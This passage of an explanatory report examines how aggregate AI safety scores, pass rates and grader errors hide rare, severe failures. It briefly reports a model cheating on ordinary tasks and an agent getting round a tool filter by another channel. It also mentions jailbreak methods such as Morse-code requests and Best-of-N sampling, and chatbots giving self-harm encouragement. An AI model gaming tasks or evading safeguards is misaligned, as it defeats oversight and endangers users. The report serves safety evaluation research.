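# How single safety scores for AI models hide rare, severe failures

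## How a safety score is built

Developers of AI models, and outside organisations that check their work, test a model by sending it prompts (the text a user gives the model) and judging its responses. A response is the text the model produces or, for a software agent, the actions it takes. Testers may send a single model thousands of prompts about weapons, self-harm, fraud or hate speech. The people who choose a model or approve its release cannot read all the responses, so testers summarise the many results in one number, called a safety score, such as "99% safe".

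According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety test results inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests people designed.

Condensing test results into a single score works badly for tail failures, which are rare in testing or use but severe when they happen. If a chatbot refuses 9,999 of 10,000 requests for help with a nerve agent and answers the other, that answer is a tail failure, but it lowers the chatbot's score by only 0.01 percentage points.

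### From response to decision

AILuminate, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with rules for scoring) from the nonprofit MLCommons, uses most of the steps in building a safety score. As *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes, the test sends a chatbot a prompt such as "How do I make a bomb?" and records one response. A grader, which can be a person or a model, then labels the response as violating if it breaks the test's written safety standard, for example by giving working bomb instructions, or as safe if it doesn't, as with a refusal. AILuminate's grader is a group of language models trained for the job, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check its accuracy.

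Once the grader has labeled each test response, testers calculate the score from the labels alone. The pass rate is the share of responses labeled safe, and the failure rate is the rest, so 990 safe responses out of 1,000 give a pass rate of 99.0% and a failure rate of 1.0%. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use such two-way counts as their main or only measure.

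Testers who try to break a model usually report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a violating response. An adversarial attempt is a prompt worded to get past the model's refusals. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But 1,179 of the 4,508 people who took part, or 26%, broke a model at least once.

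Testers also sort prompts into hazard categories, which are kinds of harm that they test separately, such as weapons or self-harm. AILuminate has twelve. Each category has its own failure rate, and a single score has to combine them. One way is the pooled average, the failure rate over all responses, which gives more weight to categories with more prompts. Another is the category average, the mean of the categories' rates, with equal or chosen weights. For example, if a model fails none of 900 prompts on offensive language and 10 of 100 on weapons, its pooled average is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Its category average with equal weights is the mean of 0% and 10%, or 5%. Both methods allow compensation, meaning that a good result in one category makes up for a bad one in another. Here, the model fails 10% of weapons prompts, but its perfect record on offensive language lowers the overall failure rate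 to 1% or 5%.

A benchmark may then convert the overall score into a grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses a five-step scale, on which "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system. The main argument for grades is that non-experts can act on them.

Inside AI companies, the corresponding label is a risk tier, a level in a developer's safety framework that requires set safeguards once a model reaches it. For example, in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its protections met the Level 3 standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The level comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a voluntary framework that the company has revised repeatedly; version 3.4 took effect in July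 2026.

In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it with added safeguards, or hold it back. In practice, this decision may draw on several scores and a tier at once, and these may not measure the same kind of thing.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, includes a virology test. Human experts scored 22.0% on it, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model used for comparison, scored 40.7%. A higher score on this test means more potential for harm, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would help someone who wanted to make a virus.

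That depends partly on propensity, what a model tends to do. The same report has a separate chapter on propensities and measures one of them, the tendency to produce statements that contradict what the model has learned. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate. Such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion, and skill does not explain the difference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes the two measurements by their purpose in risk assessment. Testers look for dangerous capabilities to learn what harm is possible, and they study propensities to learn how likely the system is to use those capabilities.

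Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's refusals, and any filters around it, hold up when someone tries to defeat them. Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested performed less safely on adversarial prompts. Attacks can be very simple. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

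Developers' reports often present these measurements separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 assesses capabilities, then safeguards, honesty and alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend). Gray Swan's tracker also gives separate figures. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a single attack attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding on chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance on biological weapons, and the model cheated in 0.8% of its runs on ordinary tasks. The average of the three figures, 1.7%, is not the rate of any of these failures.

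Public indexes combine unlike measurements, sometimes for a good reason. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) merges five evaluations, one of which applies common attack techniques. It combines the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. But a middling score could belong to a model that complies with harmful requests under attack or to one that refuses harmless questions, and a buyer would want to know which. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) had earlier grouped five benchmarks, including BBQ, which tests for social bias, and HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests and attacks.

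Statistical evidence suggests that "safety" in this broad sense is several things, which a single average cannot show separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

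### Two models with the same pass rate

Even within one kind of evaluation, two very different models can get the same score. Suppose models A and B both take the invented test above, with 900 prompts on offensive language and 100 on weapons. Each fails 10 prompts, model A by using mild profanity and model B by giving weapons instructions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on offensive language (900 prompts) | 10 (1.1%) | 0 (0%) |
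| Failures on weapons (100 prompts) | 0 (0%) | 10 (10%) |
| Pooled average | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Category average, equal weights | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Pass rate | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard of pass rates. If a reference system also failed 10 prompts, both models would get a grade of "Good" on a scale like AILuminate's.

Building a safety score first discards severity, which is how much harm a failure would do. The grader labels a response "violating" whether it contains a swear word that may annoy someone or a usable weapon design that could kill people. No later calculation on the labels can recover the difference.

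The test sends each prompt once, so the score doesn't show what happens when someone repeats a prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and an answer an hour later. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that a model fails on a given prompt each time it is sent. If a model gives in on 3 of every 100 tries over the long run, that probability is 3%. The test would produce about ten failures, as it did for Model B, in two quite different situations. Ten of the hundred weapons prompts might work every time and the other ninety never, or all hundred might work one time in ten. In the second situation, a person who sends any one of the prompts 22 times has a 90% chance of getting instructions.

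In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, none worded to trick the model. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each request with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

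The pooled average doesn't show which categories the failures are in. The category average keeps some of this information, since it separates 0.6% from 5.0%, but a reader who sees only "5.0%" cannot tell that the failures involve weapons. Weighting the categories differently would also change the number.

The uncertainty in a safety score is easy to overlook. If 1,000 prompts are a random draw from the requests that matter and ten of them produce failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For model B's weapons failures, measured on only 100 prompts, the interval runs from about 5% to 18%. A score of "99.0%" looks more exact than these intervals justify. The intervals are also valid only if the labels are correct. A grader that wrongly flagged one in a hundred safe responses would report about ten failures in 1,000 prompts even if the model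 had none.

Model A had a clean result on the weapons prompts, meaning the tester observed no failures, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would get through 100 of them without a failure 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

### Rare failures at scale

A failure rate of 1.0% is high compared with the rates that matter for a widely used model. Suppose that a model fails on one query in a million, and that people send it a billion queries a day:

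1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day.

A model that fails on one message in a million and handles a billion messages a day would fail 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic alone at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which would mean 2,500 failures a day at the same rate. If the model also failed on one test prompt in a million, a 1,000-prompt test would show no failures 999 times in 1,000.

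These figures are averages over many days. Angell and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce an average of at least one harmful output a day. If the chance is exactly one in a million and the queries fail independently of each other, the probability of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With a billion queries, the probability of a day without any failure is practically zero.

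Whether 1,000 failures a day is serious depends on how harmful each one is. A thousand mild swear words among a billion responses would barely matter, but the same number of weapons instructions would be an emergency, even if most of the people who received them couldn't use them.

Estimating daily failures also requires a failure rate that fits the traffic. Safety tests consist largely of prompts that invite harm, which ordinary users seldom send, so multiplying model B's 1.0% failure rate by a billion daily queries would overstate its failures. If one query in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, the model receives 10,000 such requests a day. If it fails on 10% of them, as it did on the test's weapons prompts, it would give instructions 1,000 times a day. Applying its pooled failure rate of 1.0% to the same requests would give an estimate of only 100.

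## Counting every failure as equally bad

When a grader scores each response as 0 (safe) or 1 (violating), the score doesn't show how severe a violation is, as with Models A and B. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produced a joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla when an attacker asked for fake news. The model also noted that the story was false. One common grading method searches the response for refusal phrases. It finds none here, so it records a successful attack and gives the response a 1, as it would for working bomb instructions.

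Some graders rate responses on a scale, then reduce each rating to success or failure. Wan and colleagues had a language model rate 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only the 5s. A reader who sees only the 4.6% can't tell that fewer than a third of those successes were rated 5.

### How many benchmarks record severity

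Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on binary labels. They also checked how many record severity. To find the benchmarks, they searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, plus a preprint library, for papers that mention a benchmark along with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They then sorted the benchmarks in batches, noting how each handles probability and severity. After 160 benchmarks they found no new patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

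Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 (about 7% of all the benchmarks) justify their levels, for example with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 use the authors' own judgment or labels from a language model, or give no reason.

These percentages may not hold for the whole field, because the team did not choose the 210 benchmarks at random and stopped when it saw no new patterns. The sample is also broad, and a test for gender bias in translation needs a severity scale less than a test about weapons does.

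Testers can make a yes-or-no label reflect some severity by moving the threshold. When Wan and colleagues labeled responses by hand, they counted a response to a weapons or hacking request as a failure if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work. They counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. This excludes harmless stories like the one about a pizza-powered Tesla, but every failure that passes the threshold still counts as 1, however severe it is.

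### Expected harm

Safety engineers usually judge a hazard by how often it happens and how much damage it does. Expected harm combines the two. For each type of failure, multiply its frequency by its severity, then add up the results:

expected harm per response = Σ fᵢ × sᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of responses that fail in way i, and sᵢ is the average harm of one such failure. If every sᵢ equals 1, the sum is the failure rate.

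Suppose a swear word does 1 unit of harm, a wrong medicine dose 100, and usable weapons instructions 10,000. Two invented models compare as follows.

| Failures per 10,000 responses | Severity | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong medicine doses | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Weapons instructions | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure rate | | 2.05% | 0.25% |
| Expected harm per response | | 0.07 | 1.04 |

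Model D fails about one-eighth as often as Model C, but its expected harm is 15 times as high. A severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses accounts for 96% of that harm. A test with 1,000 prompts would miss it nine times in ten, and the testers would then estimate Model D's expected harm at about 0.04, below Model C's. So the formula corrects for severity only when severe failures appear in the data or the testers estimate them in some other way.

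### From a failure rate to a sum of money

Yu and colleagues carry out a calculation of this kind for copyright, with dollars as the unit of harm. They multiply a benchmark failure rate by the steps that lie between a bad response and a court award. With their inputs before rounding, it goes like this:

1. A platform with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries a day, handles 3.65 million queries a year.
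2. About 1% of real chatbot queries use a known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. That makes about 35,000 a year.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of copyright requests inside such prompts, which gives about 210 infringing responses.
4. US federal courts receive about 3,944 copyright cases a year, against roughly 2 million takedown notices. If 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, the platform faces 0.4 lawsuits a year.
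5. A typical award is $31,591, so the expected loss is about $13,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round every input to a power of ten or half a power and get $10,000.

They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and several inputs are weak. The 1% in the second step includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright, but it leaves out people who ask for protected text without a jailbreak. The fourth step assumes that an infringing chatbot response is as likely to end in court as an infringement that has already drawn a takedown notice. Usually only the user sees the response, so the true likelihood is probably much lower.

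The calculation is meant to account for severity, but its last step still underweights the worst cases because it uses a typical award. Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of 202 awards from 2011 to 2020 and converted the result back to dollars. They chose this method deliberately, to show the loss under typical conditions. But an expected loss requires the ordinary mean, which a few multimillion-dollar awards pull far higher. If the logarithms follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary mean is about $400,000, and the expected loss rises to about $165,000 a year.

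### Heavy-tailed severity

Court awards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme awards are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, looked for a similar pattern in the factual errors of 21 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Most of these errors would not count as violations in a safety test, but the same question about severity applies.

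Each model answered 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Other language models graded the answers from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong year for a major event scores 2.0, an answer built around the wrong law scores 3.0, and a largely invented answer, such as a made-up court case, scores 4.0.

To summarise a model's errors, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

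log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b × m

N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, a reflects the total number of errors, and the slope b measures how quickly the number of errors falls as severity rises. Raising m by one point reduces N to a tenth of its value if b = 1, and to about a third if b = 0.5. A lower slope means that a larger share of a model's errors are severe.

Wang then compared models with similar accuracy. Using human-consensus scores, 85 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Using the model graders alone, the count was 31. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each answered 58.6% of questions wrong, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. By the formula, each extra point of severity would leave 22% of DeepSeek's errors but only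 8% of Ministral's.

Wang's own counts don't support this example. By those counts, DeepSeek made 4,261 errors of severity 3.0 or higher per million questions, and Ministral made 4,260. At 2.5 or higher, DeepSeek made 11,028 and Ministral made 18,291. The slopes probably don't match the counts because Wang fitted each slope only above a starting severity, which an algorithm chose separately for each model. In the full results, the starting point was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. The slopes also depend heavily on the half-point steps. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models barely correlated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.16). Yet in a pilot, the human rater could reliably tell only six of the nine levels apart.

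Plain counts of severe errors are better evidence. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of errors of severity 3.0 or higher. A model with a lower error rate can also make more of the severe errors. In one set of results, Gemma-3-4B answered 38.7% of questions wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B 59.2%, but Gemma made about 63,000 errors of severity 3.0 or higher per million questions and Qwen about 3,300. In the full run of 10,000 questions, the error rates were 55.8% for Gemma and 61.2% for Qwen. Gemma made 371 errors of severity 3.0 or higher, while Qwen made 106 even at the lower threshold of 2.5.

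The absolute numbers are probably too high. In a check of 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only about one in five of the graders' verdicts of 3.0 or higher. But this overcounting does not easily explain a nearly twentyfold gap between two models.

Mild errors were a poor guide to severe ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many errors of 3.0 or higher it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only 4 of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. One reason may be that mild and severe errors differ in kind. Human raters classed 71% of the mildest errors as failures to recall a fact and none as fabrications, but they classed 39% of the most severe errors as fabrications.

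### A better mean with more harmful responses

Grading on a finer scale doesn't help if testers then average the grades. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested how five chatbots from 2024 and 2025 respond to people in a mental-health crisis. Each chatbot answered 2,044 messages three times. A team that included psychologists and people with lived experience wrote the rules for grading responses from 1 (harmful, such as encouraging self-harm) to 5 (fully appropriate). One of the five chatbots, gpt-4o-mini, did the grading.

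| Model | Mean, all messages | Harmful, all messages | Mean, suicidal thoughts | Harmful, suicidal thoughts | Mean, self-harm | Harmful, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | 4.93 | 0.35% | 4.90 | 1.20% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 4.84 | 0.96% | 4.70 | 1.92% |
| grok-4-fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 4.48 | 6.40% | 3.73 | 17.51% |
| llama-4-scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.33 | 2.19% | 4.10 | 4.80% |
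| gpt-4o-mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 3.67 | 1.14% | 3.75 | 2.88% |

Grok-4-fast has a higher overall mean score than gpt-4o-mini but gave harmful responses about six times as often. On messages about suicide, it leads by more in mean score but was still more than five times as likely to respond harmfully. On self-harm, the two means are almost equal, but Grok-4-fast's harmful response rate is 17.5% and gpt-4o-mini's is 2.9%. Grok-4-fast's responses on self-harm were mostly either good or very bad, with 65% scoring above 3.6 and 28% scoring 2.3 or lower. Only 5% of gpt-4o-mini's responses scored that low.

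The overall means are high partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis, and every model averaged at least 4.9 on those. None of the models gave a harmful response to a message about an anxiety crisis.

GPT-4o-mini graded its own responses, which could have lowered its harmful rate, although it also gave itself the lowest mean score. The self-harm figures come from only 139 messages, but the gap between 17.5% and 2.9% is far outside Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' confidence intervals. They argue that in suicide prevention the rare worst responses matter more than the mean.

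Averaging scores on a five-point scale lets small improvements offset a severe failure. If four replies become slightly warmer and rise from 4 to 5, while another starts encouraging self-harm and drops from 5 to 1, the mean stays the same.

### Severity scales in use

Some scales that look like severity scales measure how far the model complied. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, gives a response 0 for complying with a harmful request, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal. An ambiguous answer about nerve agents therefore scores higher than an insult written on request, even if the answer does more harm.

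*Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes an evaluation with two separate scales from 1 to 7, one for how likely a response is to harm a particular user and one for how bad that harm would be. Advising someone with no income to take on a large debt gets a 7 for likelihood. The same advice could get a lower likelihood rating for a user with savings, but the severity rating doesn't depend on the user's situation.

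*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades each test run of a software agent by the most severe action the agent took, on a scale starting at L0. Without a filter on the agent's tools, the attack succeeded in 48% of runs against GPT-4o mini, while 70% of runs reached L3 or higher. With the filter, the attack success rate fell to zero, but one run (2%) still reached L4 because the agent found another channel. An agent can evidently do damage without achieving the attacker's goal, and a success rate doesn't count that damage. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one set of tasks and one family of attacks.

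Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the points:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
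- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for example when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. They can therefore give a high level to a jailbreak with one extreme result, even if it scores low on three other questions.

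The answer to the first question depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would be rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's levels measure more than severity as this report uses the term. The last two questions are about how soon and how easily an attack could happen, which is closer to likelihood. Multiplying a CJS level by an estimate of how often attackers use the jailbreak would therefore partly count likelihood twice.

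### Are severity numbers arbitrary?

The figure that makes weapons instructions 10,000 times as bad as a swear word is a guess, so an expected harm of "1.04 units" looks much more exact than it is. Yu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether neighbouring levels on a scale represent equal steps in harm. People also disagree about how harmful a response is. In one study cited by Yu and colleagues, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. They also report the researcher Roel Dobbe's argument that AI failures come from interactions between people, institutions and software, so calculating their probability and severity may give false assurance.

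But a pass/fail label also assigns weights, and they are all equal. Anyone who uses failure rates to decide whether Model C or Model D is safer has assumed that weapons instructions are no worse than a swear word, which is a worse guess than weighting them 10,000 times as heavily. A failure rate avoids this assumption only if it is treated as a count of failures and not used to judge which model is safer.

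Rough weights are often good enough. If the other weights stay the same, Model D has the higher expected harm whenever weapons instructions are more than 280 times as bad as a swear word. People can agree that they are without agreeing on a weight of 10,000. If the tipping point were 3 or 4, rough weights wouldn't settle the comparison, and the testers should say so. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers know that their risk estimates are incomplete. The engineers use these estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins.

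Expected harm has a problem that better weights wouldn't solve. The formula adds harms together, so 10,000 swear words can count as much as one set of weapons instructions, and many people would reject that equivalence no matter how many swear words it took. Testers can avoid making the comparison by publishing the number of failures at each severity level.

Such counts are sometimes enough to rank two models without any weights. If one model has no more failures than another at or above every severity level, and fewer at some, its expected harm is lower under any weights that rise with severity. In Wang's counts, DeepSeek-V3.2 comes very close to meeting this condition against Ministral-14B, although it had seemed the riskier of the two based on the slopes. Their error rates are practically the same, and DeepSeek has no more errors than Ministral at every listed threshold from 1.5 up, except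 at 3.0, where it has one more per million.

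## Grader error and calibration by category

Any count of failures, weighted by severity or not, depends on correct labels, and graders make two kinds of mistake. The false-safe rate is the share of violating responses that a grader labels safe, and the false-violating rate is the share of safe responses that it labels violating. In practice, careful human reviewers decide the correct labels, and they also make mistakes.

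If p is the true failure rate, the grader will on average report:

observed rate = p × (1 − false-safe rate) + (1 − p) × false-violating rate

Real failures that the grader catches come before the plus sign, and false alarms come after it. Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − false-violating rate) / (1 − false-safe rate − false-violating rate)

The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

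*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio chatbots safer, compares human and model-grader labels for the same 500 responses. People labeled 186 responses violating and 314 safe. The grader missed 3 of the 186 (1.6%) and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 (13.7%), so by its labels, the chatbot's failure rate was 45.2%. The correction formula gives (0.452 − 0.137) / (1 − 0.016 − 0.137) = 0.372, which matches the human figure of 37.2%. In all 43 false alarms, the chatbot had refused and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous.

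The match is guaranteed here because the error rates come from the same 500 responses. Testers normally measure a grader's error rates on a small human-labeled set, the calibration set, and use them to correct the results of a much larger test. The correction is right only if the grader has the same error rates on both.

### When real failures are rare

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses with a true failure rate of 0.1%, or ten failures. The grader catches all ten but has a false-violating rate of 1%, so it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 safe responses. The measured failure rate is therefore 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A model with twice as many real failures would score only 1.2%. By chance alone, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about ten from one test to the next, as many as there are real failures in the first model.

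The correction helps only if testers know the false-violating rate precisely. If they estimate it at 0.9%, the corrected failure rate doubles to 0.2%, and if they estimate it at 1.1%, the corrected rate falls to zero. To measure the false-violating rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, they would have to label about 38,000 safe responses, almost four times as many as the whole test contains.

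Having people read only the 110 flagged responses takes much less work and removes the false alarms, but the testers still wouldn't know whether the grader had caught every failure. If they read 1,000 of the other 9,890 responses and found no failures, those 9,890 could still include about 30 that the grader missed.

A grader's designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's grader to minimise the false-safe rate, because safety-trained models seldom violate the standard and the grader has to catch them when they do. That is sensible for finding failures but less helpful for estimating how common they are, since almost all the responses are safe and even a small false-violating rate can produce more false violations than there are real ones.

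### The MLCommons jailbreak grader

A group of language models grades the responses in MLCommons' newer jailbreak test, which covers eight open-weight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this grader has a false-safe rate of 16.4% and a false-violating rate of 37.9%, meaning it flagged more than a third of the safe responses. The team chose it as the best balance among the candidates but says its errors are still above target.

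The human labels cover 859 responses, drawn from 15 prompts, ten attacks and twelve models. Nine reviewers labeled 40 of them and agreed closely on which were violating (a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). One person labeled the other 819, so any quirks in that person's judgment count as grader error. The team used these same labels to choose the grader, which may make its measured error rates lower than they would be on new responses.

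Across the whole benchmark, the grader labeled 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks as violating. Putting these figures into the correction gives:

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.164 − 0.379) = −0.42

A failure rate of −42% is impossible. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses and catches 83.6% of violating ones would produce a failure rate of at least 37.9%, even for models that never failed. The benchmark's overall rate is half that, and its published averages for hazard and attack categories are all below 37.9%.

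So the error rates from the calibration set can't hold uniformly across the benchmark. Maple and colleagues don't make this calculation; the conclusion is inferred from their figures. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if only 100 of the 859 labeled responses were safe, a 95% confidence interval for the false-violating rate would run from about 29% to 48%.

A more likely reason is that the two sets contain different mixtures of responses. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 50% of harmless stories written in reply to role-play prompts. If stories make up three-quarters of the safe responses in the calibration set, the grader's false-violating rate there is 38%. If they make up a fifth of the safe responses in the benchmark, the rate falls to 11.6%, and the corrected failure rate is about 10%. If they make up a tenth, the corrected rate is about 15%, so we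 can't tell which corrected rate is right without knowing the benchmark's mixture.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge that grader error may vary by attack, hazard and model. They warn readers not to treat the failure rates as precise, and they do not publish each model's results by hazard, partly because of grader error. They still consider the grader stable enough to grade models against a reference model, since errors common to both partly cancel out.

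If a grader has the same error rates on two models, it preserves their order as long as it is more likely to flag a violating response than a safe one, but it shrinks the ratio between their failure rates. For example, if one model fails 1% of the time and another 2%, a grader that flags every failure but also wrongly flags 10% of safe responses gives measured rates of 10.9% and 11.8%. The second model's failure rate then appears about 8% higher than the first's, when it is actually twice as high.

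### How errors vary by harm, language and attack

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measured grader error separately for five kinds of harm. Experts at the research organisation FAR.AI labeled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts, then re-read the 84 where they disagreed with the automated grader. The grader wrongly flagged only 8 of 354 safe responses but missed many violating ones.

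| Kind of harm | Violating responses | Missed by the grader | False-safe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33.3% | 22.7–45.9% |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 26.9% | 16.8–40.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 22.9% | 13.3–36.5% |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19.0% | 10.0–33.3% |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11.4% | 5.0–24.0% |

Suppose this grader flags 10% of a model's responses on biology and 10% on cyberattacks. If none of these flags are false alarms, the true failure rates would be about 15% and 11%. The two categories would look equally safe, but the grader would understate the biology failure rate more.

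The human labels were imperfect too. When the experts re-read the disputed responses without seeing the earlier verdicts, they reversed 18 of the 84 labels. They didn't re-read the responses where they had agreed with the grader, so any mistakes they shared with it could remain.

Graders disagree about what counts as safe for some kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six model graders the same 356 English responses from a chatbot. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The graders' agreement about safety was 0.60 on violence and other overt harms, but −0.04 on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses in this second group unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot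 shouldn't give such advice, and the other graders did not. No correction formula can resolve this disagreement, because the graders are applying different standards. The study had no human labels, so it shows that the graders were inconsistent but not which ones were wrong.

In the same experiment, agreement on overt harms also varied by language, falling from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe even though it lacked one too. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes compared a model grader with human reviewers in ten languages and concluded that people are still needed, especially for subtle harms and mixed responses. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the tested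 models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four graders with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, one popular grader was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's answers. These figures would understate the grader's accuracy on a whole test, because the set contains only responses that another grader had already flagged, which excludes most easy cases, such as clear refusals. But flagged responses are the ones counted in an attack success rate.

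False alarms also inflate the measured success rates of some attacks. Best-of-N sends many variations of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates as most harmful. At a false-violating rate of 1%, the grader has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred harmless responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for grader error.

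Adding more graders doesn't reliably help, because on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Keeping only the 41 requests that the graders handled best would raise average accuracy to 70%, but the test would then leave out harms that are hard to recognise.

### Calibrating within each category

Calibration by category means measuring the grader's errors separately for each hazard, language and attack type. It takes four steps:

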